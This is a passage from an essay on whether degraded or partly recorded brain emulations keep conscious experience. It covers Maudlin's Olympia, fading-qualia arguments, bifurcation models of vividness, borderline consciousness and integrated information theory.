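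Mallah adds that an opponent could use Chalmers's reply against the original argument by claiming that silicon chips gradually destroy Joe's beliefs while preserving his behavior. This objection is less convincing. The recording's parts don't affect one another, which is a reason to deny that it has beliefs, but Joe's chips affect one another just as neurons do. The opponent would need a separate argument that beliefs require biology.

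### Parts that do nothing

Even if Chalmers is right about beliefs, it may still seem strange that a branch the robot never takes could affect what it feels now. Maudlin raised this worry in 1989 with a machine he called Olympia.

Maudlin starts with a computer called Klara, whose program supposedly produces a toothache. Klara stores information in water troughs, each either full or empty. For one run, he arranges the troughs in the order in which Klara uses them. A simple mechanical arm can then move along the row, filling and emptying the right troughs. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't carrying out any interesting computation.

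To restore the missing responses, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara held still by a block of wood. If the water level differs from its level in the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over. The complete machine, Olympia, responds correctly to every input. When it repeats the original run, no float moves, so the copies of Klara do nothing.

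A computationalist has to conclude that the arm produces a toothache when the chains are attached but not when they are missing, though exactly the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin also imagines the chains rusting a little more between runs. Eventually they would snap before they could pull out a block, and the toothache would suddenly stop, with no change in what happens during a run. He thinks an experience depends on what a system is doing at the time, so he concludes that running the right program isn't enough to produce one.

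He also warns computationalists that giving up this principle makes it less plausible that silicon neurons would preserve a mind. People find the idea plausible because they assume that only the pattern of activity matters. If an untouched piece of metal in an idle machine can end a toothache, it is hard to be confident that replacing nerve fibers with copper wires makes no difference. This weakens the simple intuition behind neuron replacement more than it weakens Chalmers's argument, which depends on how implausible it is for Joe to be so wrong about his experience.

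In the talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley (2006) accepts that experience can depend on what a system would do in other circumstances. He denies that this conflicts with physicalism, because ordinary causal explanations often appeal to such facts too. He also argues that two computational states can't differ in what they would do without differing in some actual property. For example, a rusty chain has a different structure from a sound one even when nothing pulls on either.

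Chrisley also objects that Bishop's argument proves too much. If it can't matter how a system would respond to inputs it never receives, then computational states can't explain anything, including facts about computation. For example, during ten ticks of light, the altered box does exactly what the original does, but only the original is detecting light. To explain that difference, we have to consider what each box would do in the dark.

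These replies answer the objection that unused responses aren't physical. Maudlin's chains remain just as odd, because the rust is a physical difference that has no effect on the run. Bishop could also agree that detecting light depends on what a box would do, but hold that experience depends only on what actually happens. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* also describes this view.

Chalmers responds that it is already hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, so accepting that some of the relevant properties are dispositions adds little difficulty. This is a fair defense, but it gives little positive reason to accept the view. Bostrom's split computer, in which insulation alone produced a second stream of consciousness, may provide such a reason.

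A computationalist could also deny that Olympia runs the program in the right way. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports Colin Klein's objection that Olympia relies on answers from an earlier computation, and so isn't the kind of computer that should be conscious. Kanai and Ma propose the more general rule that a system's unused responses count only if the parts responsible for them are also active during the actual run. The copies of Klara are idle, so under this rule attaching them to the arm makes no difference. A recording fails for the simpler reason that it has no other responses.

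Under this rule, the replay neurons destroy organization that counts, because each one replaces a neuron that was doing something. Deleting the robot's unused branches removes only idle parts, if each branch is a separate piece of code. Bishop would then be right that the first and last robots have the same experience, but both might have none. A brain has no such separate pieces to delete, because the same membranes and synapses are responsible for a neuron's actual response and for its responses to other inputs.

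Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, found a way to remove a network's responses to other inputs while leaving every working part in place. They simulated five neurons connected to two input nodes. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated only one node and one neuron. After recording the response to green, they attached a voltage clamp to each neuron. The clamp compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ.

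When Gidon and colleagues showed the network green light again, the neurons drove one another as before and the clamps injected nothing. With red light, the clamps made all five neurons fire as if the light were green. Switching on the clamps therefore rules out every other firing pattern without affecting the response to green. The researchers think computational functionalists must accept the paradoxical result that this can alter consciousness.

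It isn't clear how Kanai and Ma's rule applies here. The clamps inject no current, which suggests leaving them out of the description, in which case the experience stays the same. But Kanai and Ma also identify a system's organization by how it would respond if we interfered with its parts, and the clamps would cancel any such interference.

### Removing parts of the brain

Mallah thinks the replay neurons are a distraction. He proposes removing part of a brain and feeding the right signals into the cut edges, so that the rest works exactly as it did in the intact brain. He then removes more and more until nothing is left. Nobody would expect the experience to stay the same throughout, and it is implausible that all of it vanishes at a single step, so there must be less and less of it along the way.

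In his example, a person adds 23 and 45. The intact brain thinks that 23 plus 45 equals 68, with nothing to carry. If we remove the parts that handle the final digits, the remaining brain thinks that twenty-something plus forty-something equals sixty-something, with nothing to carry. It doesn't notice a gap, because it receives the usual signals that the rest of the sum is in order. It believes that it has added two two-digit numbers, but the thought that 3 plus 5 equals 8 is missing.

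Mallah concludes that consciousness becomes more and more partial without dimming. He thinks computationalists should treat Bishop's series the same way, since a replay neuron only supplies signals to the parts that still work. A half-recorded emulation would then have whatever experience its working half could have alone.

This gives computationalists a consistent answer to Bishop, but it doesn't refute him. Removing tissue eliminates both activity and responses, while replacing neurons with recordings can preserve the activity and eliminate only the responses. Treating the two as equivalent assumes that activity without responses contributes nothing to experience, which Bishop denies.

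Mallah's account also leaves a smaller version of the original problem. If we remove a visual area one neuron at a time, the emulation might lose its visual field in patches. With 10,000 patches, each loss would be a ten-thousandth of the field, which is much easier to accept than losing everything at once. But a single patch of red probably depends on many neurons, and something must happen to the patch as those neurons are removed. Mallah allows that what remains might become "fuzzy", rather than each piece being either present or absent.

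He notes that opponents of Chalmers who believe that only biological neurons contribute to Joe's experience could describe it in the same way. But Joe's mistaken belief that he sees bright red would be no less strange than if he saw pale pink.

### Which kind of loss fits which emulation

In both Mallah's partial experience and Bostrom's smaller quantity of experience, what remains is as vivid as before. Mallah's case leaves some pieces of the experience whole and removes the others, while Bostrom's keeps every piece in a smaller quantity. Mallah's case is the reverse of Bostrom's partly doubled computer, in which some pieces existed twice.

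The table compares three emulations of a person at the basketball game, using 0.85 as an example of a reduced quantity. The noisy emulations happen to make no errors.

| Degraded emulation | Red uniforms | Roar of the crowd | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in every part | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Recordings in place of the visual areas | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in the visual areas only | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

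Mallah's picture fits an emulation whose engineer saves computing power by replacing a whole region with stored signals that feed the rest. Bostrom's picture fits noise that affects every part equally. If the noise affects only one region, we can combine the two pictures by giving each piece of the experience its own quantity. Neither picture covers the emulation that can distinguish only 10 shades of red, which may have a whole stream of experience with fewer distinctions in it.

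Scattered replay neurons are a more awkward case. Suppose we replace a random 15% of the brain's neurons with replay neurons. No region is missing, but the damage is widespread. A chain of ten neurons can pass a change from one end to the other only if none of them is a replay neuron, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Real neurons have many inputs, so some changes would get through by other routes. If we concentrated the replay neurons in one area instead, chains elsewhere would be unaffected.

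Bostrom's smooth loss in the quantity of experience seems to fit this emulation better than Mallah's missing pieces, but we can't calculate that quantity from how often the parts go wrong on this run, because a replay neuron gives the right output every time the run is repeated. The altered box is also reliable when the light stays on for all ten ticks, but that is the only one of the 1,024 possible sequences for which its whole response is correct. To measure how much experience a partly recorded emulation has, we would have to consider inputs it never receives and decide how much weight to give each.

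## Sudden loss of experience and borderline cases

Chalmers, Bostrom and Mallah disagree about how experience would leave a degraded brain or emulation, but all three find it implausible that experience would stop at a single small step. If they are wrong, an emulation could have full experience at one level of noise and none at a barely higher one, with no fading in between.

Small causes can have large effects. A beam bends slightly more with each added weight, and then it snaps. Chalmers grants in a note that in nonlinear systems, where effects aren't proportional to causes, one quantity can depend very sensitively on another. But the dependence is still continuous. If experience drops steeply over a short stretch of the series, it is still halfway down at some point, and the halfway case is Joe again. A very steep drop might fit within the replacement of one neuron, but replacing that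 neuron's parts one at a time would spread it out again. Chalmers adds that sensitive dependence generally comes from many gradual effects acting together, and no combination of continuous effects adds up to a jump. A discontinuous loss of experience would therefore still require a jump in a fundamental law.

He also objected that switching between a neuron and its chip would make experience blink on and off. Mogensen points out that ordinary experience may blink too. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that it comes in separate frames, with gaps we wouldn't notice because we would have no experience during them. This possibility makes blinking less strange, but it doesn't explain why one neuron out of a hundred billion should control it.

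### A tipping point for vividness

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, accept that the underlying dependence may be continuous, but they think Chalmers has overlooked a property of many systems. These systems spend most of their time close to a stable state, which they return to after a small disturbance. We usually want to know which stable states such a system has, and these can change abruptly when an underlying condition changes slightly. For example, a ball at the bottom of a dip stays there while we gradually flatten one side, until the dip disappears and the ball rolls away. Mathematicians call this kind of change a bifurcation.

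Their example, which Mogensen reports, is an equation for the vividness of a person's experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes, and L goes up and down with the number of active neurons in the brain. Vividness stays constant wherever the right side is zero. One such value is H = 0. To find the others, we divide by H and solve L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

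H² = ½ (1 ± √(1 + 4L))

When L is between −0.25 and 0, the plus sign gives a stable level of vividness and the minus sign gives a threshold. Vividness above the threshold moves toward the stable level, and vividness below it falls toward zero.

| L | Stable vividness | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Below −0.25 | Only 0 | None |

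Suppose a surgeon starts at L = 0 and lowers L by replacing neurons with chips, which don't count toward L. Vividness declines slowly at first and is still 0.71 when L reaches −0.25. At that point the stable level meets the dividing line, and both disappear. If the surgeon replaces one more neuron, vividness falls to zero, the only stable level left.

Putting that neuron back wouldn't restore the experience. Zero remains stable for every L below 0, so the patient recovers only when the surgeon puts back enough neurons to raise L above 0. This partly answers the blinking objection, because switching a single neuron back and forth would end the experience once and not bring it back.

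But the same feature creates a problem, because at L = −0.1 vividness can be stable at either 0.94 or 0. Two patients with the same neurons, chips and activity could therefore differ completely in experience just because one of them once had more chips. When a ball can rest in either of two dips, its position shows which one it is in, but the surgeon has kept the brain's activity the same throughout, so nothing in that activity differs between the two patients. A defender of the equation would have to treat vividness as an additional property that depends on its own past values.

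The first of Mogensen's two objections is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to believe that vividness follows an equation like this, and say only that we shouldn't rule it out. That may be enough to expose a gap in Chalmers's reasoning, which is their aim, but it isn't enough to make sudden loss likely.

His other objection is that H still moves continuously from a positive value to zero, so the patient passes through every level of vividness in between. We also cannot tell how fast the drop is without further assumptions. In the equation, vividness takes about 8 units of time to fall from 0.85 to 0.50 when L is −0.3, about 25 when L is −0.26, and about 310 when L is −0.2501. The drop is slowest just past the tipping point. If replacing all hundred billion neurons lowered L by 1, a patient one neuron past that point would take about a million units of time to lose most of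 their vividness. If each unit is a tenth of a second, that is more than a day, although random disturbances in a real brain would probably shorten it.

During that day the patient would be in Joe's position, insisting that the uniforms were bright red as the experience of them faded. Even before the tipping point, vividness has fallen by 29% without any change in the patient's judgments. The equation therefore replaces a long fade across the series with a shorter fade across the series and a second fade over time. Mogensen argues that counting only stable levels of vividness as experience would not avoid the second fade, because any vividness above zero means there is some experience, whether or not it is stable.

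### Tipping points in real brains

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for a tipping point in hearing. They played vowels in background noise to 20 people and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They used five levels of loudness, chosen so that people would sometimes hear the vowels and sometimes miss them, with 160 trials at each level. In one session the participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In another they heard the same sounds but had unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

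To test for a tipping point, the researchers looked at how much the brain's response varied between trials of equal loudness. They couldn't rely on the average response, because a steep but smooth increase and a jump between two states can produce the same average. If the response grows smoothly with loudness, trials at each level should cluster around one value. If it jumps between two states, a barely audible vowel should produce a strong response on some trials and none on others, so the responses should vary most near the threshold of hearing.

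The smooth model fitted better for the first 250 milliseconds after the vowel, and the model with two outcomes fitted better from about 250 to 700 milliseconds. Activity in this later period hardly depended on the vowel's loudness when participants said they hadn't heard it. The researchers could also predict from the activity alone whether a person would report hearing the vowel. Given one trial with a heard vowel and one with a missed vowel, their measure would rank them correctly more than three times out of four.

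The pattern also appeared in the session without a listening task. At random moments, participants said what was on their minds, and the earlier activity predicted whether they would mention the sound. The jump is therefore less likely to have come only from the decision to report.

*Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* describes a similar sensitivity to the brain's starting state in another experiment, this one on vision. When that state differed slightly, activity still settled into its usual course, but large differences could switch it to another course, in which the person processed the image unconsciously. The dividing line in Sebastián and Martínez's equation works in much the same way.

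Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, studied a larger change, the onset of sleep, using brain recordings from 1,011 people. They defined sleep onset as the first continuous minute of a particular sleep stage. Every few seconds, they calculated about 50 features of the electrical activity and combined them into a single distance from the brain's state at sleep onset. On average, this distance stayed fairly steady until about 10 minutes before onset, then fell sharply. A curve with the same kind of tipping point as the one at L = −0.25 accounted for 96% of the variation in the average. For individuals, it accounted for 69% on average among the 603 people who stayed soundly asleep and whose recordings gave a usable fit.

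Before the tipping point, each reading also became more like the one before it, which is typical of a system that is recovering more slowly from disturbances. In a second group of 36 people, the researchers used one night's recording to predict when the same person would reach the tipping point on other nights. Their predictions were late by 0.8 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 minutes. But they didn't compare the curve with other models, so a different kind of steep change might fit just as well.

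These experiments are good evidence that brain activity can move quickly from one stable state to another, but much weaker evidence on whether experience can end suddenly. The listeners who missed a vowel were conscious the whole time and failed to experience only the vowel. The average sleeper reached the tipping point four and a half minutes before sleep onset, when standard scoring still classed 94% of people as awake. The distance to sleep then fell over minutes, through intermediate values, as Chalmers's note would lead us to expect.

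The more important limitation is that the listeners' reports changed along with their brain activity. In Chalmers's series, the chips keep the activity the same at every step, so it never crosses a tipping point. The evidence is more relevant to an emulation whose behavior has already begun to break down. If hearing depends on a response with two possible outcomes, a little extra noise might prevent the strong response. The emulation could then suddenly lose its experience of the crowd's roar, and it would stop reporting the roar at the same point.

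### When there is no fact about whether experience is present

Mogensen accepts Chalmers's claim that Joe couldn't be so wrong about his own experience, but he denies that experience must either fade or end abruptly. He suggests that midway through the series, it may be indeterminate whether the original vivid experience is present, but determinate that no other experience is present. It would then be indeterminate whether the system has any experience at all.

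He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle. Its shape has stayed the same, so it is certainly not a bronze of Plato or a fainter Aristotle. The only doubt is whether it still counts as bronze.

The same would be true of Joe if a conscious experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, as many biological theories hold. Joe's head contains the same pattern as the original person's. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether this is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody has defined how much of a brain must consist of neurons. Joe's head contains no other pattern that could be an experience of pale pink.

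This avoids a sudden loss, as in a series of 100 systems with 40 acceptable ways to draw the boundary of "brain activity." One way makes system 31 the last with any brain activity, another makes it system 32, and so on up to system 70. Under supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. Some versions also give it a degree of truth based on how many of the ways make it true, with each of the 40 counting equally here.

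| Statement | Ways that make it true | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| System 20 has the vivid experience | 40 of 40 | 1 |
| System 41 has it | 30 of 40 | 0.75 |
| System 51 has it | 20 of 40 | 0.5 |
| System 61 has it | 10 of 40 | 0.25 |
| System 51 has it and system 52 doesn't | 1 of 40 | 0.025 |

No statement like the last one is true of any pair of neighboring systems, so we can't truthfully say that experience ends at any particular step. Joe is also never both conscious and badly wrong about what he feels, because if he has any experience, it is the vivid one he reports.

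Joe may still believe that he is definitely conscious when he isn't. Mogensen doesn't find this troubling, because everyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot would wrongly say the same. Chalmers's generalization covers conscious beings, and nobody has an uncontroversial example of a borderline one to test it against. This is a good defense, but it doesn't explain why Joe would be just as sure of his vivid experience at system 61 as at system 20.

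The account needs some changes to apply to an emulation, which consists of computer hardware throughout. On a theory that requires brain activity, such an emulation never has any experience to lose. But someone who thinks that running the right program is enough for experience can make a parallel argument, because it is also vague how reliable a computer must be to count as running a program. If the unreliable gates in the flawless run had an error rate of 20%, it might be indeterminate whether the computer was running the emulation, and so whether there was a vivid experience of the basketball game. No process in the computer would be a better candidate for a faint experience of the game.

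Coarse-graining is harder to treat this way because it can change the pattern itself. The emulation that can distinguish only 10 shades of red has a pattern that might well support an experience of 10 shades. Mogensen's account requires that the emulation definitely has no experience other than the original one, and we can't say that here. His account therefore suits a coarsened emulation only if it still makes the same distinctions and the same judgments about them.

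### Faint writing

Even if no particular step ends the experience, the statement that *some* step does is true on all 40 ways of drawing the boundary. Epistemicists go further and say that vague words have exact boundaries, which we can't discover. On their view, one system in the series is the last with a vivid experience, and the next has none. Mogensen argues that even such a sudden loss wouldn't be as bad as Chalmers suggests.

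His example is a sentence written in pencil that describes a person named Teru as wearing bright yellow socks. Someone writes the sentence again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. However faint the writing gets, it still describes the socks as bright yellow, and the description disappears only when there is no longer a sentence.

Experiences also represent things. An experience of a red uniform represents the uniform as red, although the experience itself presumably isn't red. Mogensen suggests that whatever carries this content could deteriorate without changing the content, until the carrier is too degraded to carry any. In that case, Joe would keep seeing the uniforms as bright red until he saw nothing.

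Mogensen explains why Joe wouldn't notice the deterioration by using an old observation about introspection. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If people learn about their experiences mainly through what the experiences represent, Joe can be right about everything he would normally notice. Missing a change in the carrier would be an ordinary limitation, and much less surprising than mistaking pale pink for bright red.

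The analogy works well for a noisy emulation with error correction. When 62% of the lines in von Neumann's bundles were correct, the majority still signaled the same "yes" as when every line was correct. Similarly, an emulation's internal signals could become much less reliable and still represent the uniform as the same red. Merging 10 shades into one changes what the emulation represents, so it is more like rewriting the sentence to say "yellowish socks."

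It is less clear that the analogy makes a sudden loss of experience less mysterious. When a sentence becomes too faint to read, nothing remarkable happens at the last step, because what counts as a sentence depends on rules and readers that people could have chosen differently. Whether someone is in pain doesn't seem to depend on such choices. Chalmers also thinks that laws of nature connect physical processes to experience, and he objected that a sudden loss would require a jump in these laws. Someone who thinks an experience *is* a pattern of brain activity needs no such laws, so a sharp boundary for "brain" is enough to give experience a sharp boundary too. The analogy therefore helps this person much more than it helps someone who, like Chalmers, thinks experience is something further.

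### Why the whole experience has to share one fate

So far the chips could have been anywhere in Joe's brain. But if the surgeon starts with the visual areas, the problem this raised for Bostrom's proposal seems to arise here too. If experience is brain activity, we would naturally expect Joe to still hear the crowd but see nothing. He would then be definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his vision, so Chalmers's argument would apply again.

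Mogensen avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism, the view that the neural activity for hearing or pain produces experience only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that combines information from all over the brain. When the visual neurons are gone, the larger pattern in Joe's head still includes visual information, but part of that pattern now runs on silicon. The pattern must be judged as a whole to decide whether it still counts as brain activity. If it does, Joe has the complete original experience, including the red uniforms. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all. If the matter is indeterminate, then for every part of the experience it is indeterminate whether he has it.

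This doesn't imply that people with damage to their visual cortex lose all experience, or that they have hidden visual experience. Their brains form a coherent overall pattern that leaves out visual information, so they have an experience without vision.

Neural holism oddly implies that chips in Joe's visual areas make it less clear that he has a headache, even if the neurons that handle the headache are untouched. It also conflicts with Mallah's view that the working parts of a partly recorded brain keep their own share of the experience. If we extend holism to an emulation with noise only in its visual areas, the experiences of the crowd's roar and the headache become borderline along with that of the red uniforms. It would then no longer make sense to assign each piece of the experience its own quantity, as we did earlier.

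Mogensen supports the assumption with phenomenal holism, the view that a person's overall experience at a moment is more basic than its parts. On this view, a headache is conscious only because it belongs to a larger conscious whole. This would explain why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong together. Chalmers accepts the view with some reservations, which makes it hard for him to object.

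Some theories reject holism. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity confined to areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. On that view, Joe's hearing could survive the loss of his vision. But such local activity may never reach the processes people use to report what they see, so healthy people could have experiences that they can't judge accurately. Mogensen concludes that if Chalmers accepts holism, he can't rule out indeterminate experience in the series, and if he rejects it for Lamme's reasons, he loses his premise about introspection. Mogensen allows that someone might avoid both problems by rejecting holism for other reasons.

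### Whether borderline experience is possible

In a borderline case of experience, it is neither quite right to say that there is an experience nor quite right to say that there isn't. Many philosophers think such cases are impossible. Being half asleep is not an example, because a groggy person may not know where they are but is definitely having a confused experience.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues that we have to accept borderline cases because the alternatives are worse. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline. Few people can believe that nothing is conscious. Saying that everything is conscious doesn't remove the problem, because even someone who thinks that single electrons have experiences has to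 decide which collections of particles have experiences of their own. If every collection does, each particle in your body belongs to a vast number of conscious systems, most of them scattered across the universe. If only some do, the line between them and the rest must again be either sharp or vague.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line between having and lacking experience by pointing out that nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theory, for example, information could be available to one more or one fewer process, or for a slightly longer or shorter time. Nothing in the theory suggests that experience begins at an exact amount of availability. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that even familiar abrupt changes, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages when inspected closely. They think only quantum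 cases are exceptions.

The contrary intuition, that consciousness has no borderline cases, is strong. In its review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares consciousness to a light. A dim light is still definitely on, and it is hard to imagine one that is neither on nor off. We may be unable to tell whether an earthworm has experiences, but there might still be a definite answer. Mogensen lists Tye among the philosophers who think consciousness has no borderline cases, though according to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the opposite view, but not in detail.

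In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Jonathan Simon tries to turn the intuition into a proof. He starts from the premise that any borderline case has some positive description that can show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, anyone who understands "bald" can see why a man with a thin covering of hair on top is a borderline case. Simon then argues that no such description is possible for a borderline case of consciousness if we can conceive of zombies, beings physically just like people but with no experience. Even if we describe an emulation's gates, error rates and internal signals in full, we can still conceive of a system that fits the description and definitely has no experience, so the description doesn't show why this emulation is borderline. If we instead describe how things feel to the emulation, we have already said that it is conscious.

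Both premises are open to question. Someone who identifies experience with a physical process can say that zombies seem conceivable only because our concept of experience reveals so little about what experience is. They could also reject the demand for a revealing description, because if we can't see from a brain's physical description why it is definitely conscious, it is not surprising that we can't see why another system is borderline.

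Schwitzgebel answers the intuition against borderline cases by arguing that we can't imagine one from the inside, whether or not such cases exist. We would have to imagine what it is like to be in one, and if being in it were definitely like something, the case wouldn't be borderline. This is convincing, but it only removes a reason to reject borderline cases. The argument for them still rests on how strange a sharp line would be.

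Mogensen thinks Chalmers in particular can't simply assume that there are no borderline cases of experience. What counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity has good reason to expect experience to be vague too. Asking them to accept sharp boundaries comes close to asking them to give up their theory before the argument begins.

Borderline cases of consciousness may be rare in people but common in degraded emulations. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* compares the human global workspace to basketball, where it is rarely in doubt whether the ball went through the hoop. Information usually spreads through the whole brain or not at all. Similarly, the vowels in Sergent's experiment tended to produce either a strong late response or none. A different system might spread information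 to only some of its parts, and it could be indeterminate whether the result was conscious. An engineer who weakened an emulation's connections might therefore destroy the mechanism that keeps borderline cases rare in the original brain.

### A degree of truth is not a quantity

The 0.5 in the table for system 51 is a degree of truth, whereas Bostrom's fractions are amounts of experience. Mogensen draws this distinction in a note on Bostrom's proposal. Bostrom's Joe definitely has an experience, just less of it, while in Mogensen's account it is only partly true that Joe has an experience.

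Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar distinction when they discuss counting subjects. The number of subjects in a system could be a determinate fraction, such as exactly 0.3589, or it could be indeterminate between zero and one without being any number in between.

Comparing two identical systems shows the difference. If each has a quantity of experience of 0.5, together they have as much as one whole stream. Suppose instead that each is a borderline case, and that it is true to degree 0.5 that each has a whole stream. Because the systems are identical, any acceptable way of drawing the boundary has to treat them the same. Both have a stream on half of these ways, and neither does on the other half. It is therefore indeterminate whether the pair has two streams or none, but it definitely doesn't have exactly one.

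## Theories on which the physical hardware decides

A series of increasingly degraded emulations starts with a full human experience only if running a faithful enough program produces one. On some current theories it doesn't, because experience depends on the physical machine. The emulation at the basketball game may therefore never have experienced the bright red of a uniform, however closely its program followed the fan's brain. If it never did, coarsening the program would not take that experience away.

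### What integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from what experience is like. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists five features of every experience: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it forms a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. Proponents then look for physical systems whose parts affect one another in a way that has the same five features.

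To test whether a system forms a single whole, we cut some of the connections between its parts and replace the missing signals with random ones. We then measure how much less firmly the system's present state determines its past and future states. The system's integrated information, φ, is the loss from the least damaging cut, adjusted for the number of connections. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system doesn't count as one thing. The two switches in the box with the buzzer have a φ of zero because switch B copies switch A but never affects it, so cutting off everything A receives from B changes nothing.

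Many overlapping groups of parts in a brain will have some integrated information, and we can describe each group at many grains. The theory counts only the group and grain with the most integrated information. That group's full pattern of causes and effects determines what the experience is like, and another number, Φ, measures how much structure the pattern has. Researchers use the formulas as a tool, but *Integrated information theory* (2026) emphasizes that the theory doesn't regard consciousness itself as a computation.

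### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to a small circuit and a computer that simulates it. The circuit has four logic gates and the computer has 117, according to *Only what exists can cause* (2022). The computer does everything the circuit does, but the circuit is a single whole with a rich structure, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some small groups of the computer's gates have integrated information, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whichever circuit the computer simulated.

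Loading a new program changes the pattern of ones and zeros in a computer's memory, but the computer's gates keep the same connections and follow the same rules. Integrated information theory assesses a system by those connections and rules. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* adds that two systems whose overall states change in exactly the same way can still differ in integrated information, because their components may interact differently.

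Nobody has done this calculation for a machine that could run a brain emulation. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch write in *Consciousness* (2014) that they suspect such a machine would break up into many tiny systems with little integrated information, because each gate in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. The 117-gate computer supports their suspicion only by analogy.

If they are right, an engineer who replaces an emulation's branching neurons with point neurons does not change its experience. Any experience belongs to small groups of gates and has nothing to do with basketball. But changing the chip could matter a great deal. Findlay and colleagues apply the theory to both evolved and engineered systems, so it doesn't require living tissue. If the engineer built a separate physical unit for each neuron and wired them together as in the brain, the emulation might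 acquire a full human experience without saying anything different.

### Why a coarser description can be stronger

On such a chip, coarseness and noise would matter again, sometimes in unexpected ways. Integrated information is hard to calculate by hand, but effective information, a simpler related measure, shows how coarseness and noise interact. Erik Hoel and colleagues used it in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013) to compare fine and coarse descriptions of the same system.

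To calculate effective information, we put a system into each of its n states equally often and see what it does next. For each starting state, we measure in bits how much the resulting probabilities differ from the average over all starting states. Effective information is the mean of these differences:

EI = (1/n) Σₛ Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ [p(t|s) / p̄(t)]

Here p(t|s) is the probability that state s leads to state t, and p̄(t) is the average probability of t.

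In one four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states. Starting in state 1, 2 or 3 narrows the possible next states from four to three, which gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. Starting in state 4 narrows them to one, which gives 2 bits. The mean is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

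Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state gives a coarser system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Each starting state therefore narrows two possibilities to one, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description leaves out only distinctions that made no difference to what happened next. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, shows that the gap widens in larger systems of this kind. With eight states, seven of them random among themselves, the fine description has just over half a bit of effective information, and this approaches zero as states are added, while the coarse description always has 1 bit.

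Grouping doesn't always help. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1. We then gradually add noise that sends the system to one of the other two states in this group instead of the correct next state.

| Chance of a wrong step | Four states (bits) | Three states grouped (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.31 | 1.00 |
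| 38% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 67% (fully random) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Noise reduces the effective information of the fine description but not of the coarse one. Grouping the states halves the effective information when there is no noise, but increases it when noise exceeds about 38%. If experience followed the strongest description, a very small increase in noise at that threshold would replace a four-state structure with a two-state one. The quantity of experience would not jump, because both descriptions have 1 bit of effective information there, but its quality might. This jump wouldn't need the discontinuous law of nature that Chalmers found implausible, because it comes from a rule that picks the highest value. A defender of integrated information theory could accept it on those grounds.

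The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes the comparison in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. The fine description gives each of the four states a weight of 1/4. If we keep those weights when we group the first three states, the group gets 3/4 and state 4 gets 1/4. The coarse description then carries 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. The extra information appears only because Hoel resets the weights to one half each.

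Hoel defends this by comparing a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which gets more information through a noisy line by using only signals that the noise won't confuse. *Consilience in Causation* also finds that more than a dozen other measures of causation can favor coarse descriptions. This defense is reasonable if the goal is to find the most useful description for controlling a system. It is less convincing if the answer decides where there is experience, because it is hard to believe that the weights we choose could affect what anyone feels. The same worry applies to integrated information theory, whose formulas also give every state equal weight.

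### Why a perfect gate scores zero

Earlier versions of integrated information theory gave high scores to deterministic systems. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revise the measure so that a system scores above zero only if it has more than one possible next state (differentiation) and makes one of those states more likely than the rest (specification). They cap φ at the smaller of the two values. φ is therefore zero both for a fully deterministic system, which has only one possible next state, and for a fully random one, in which every next state is equally likely.

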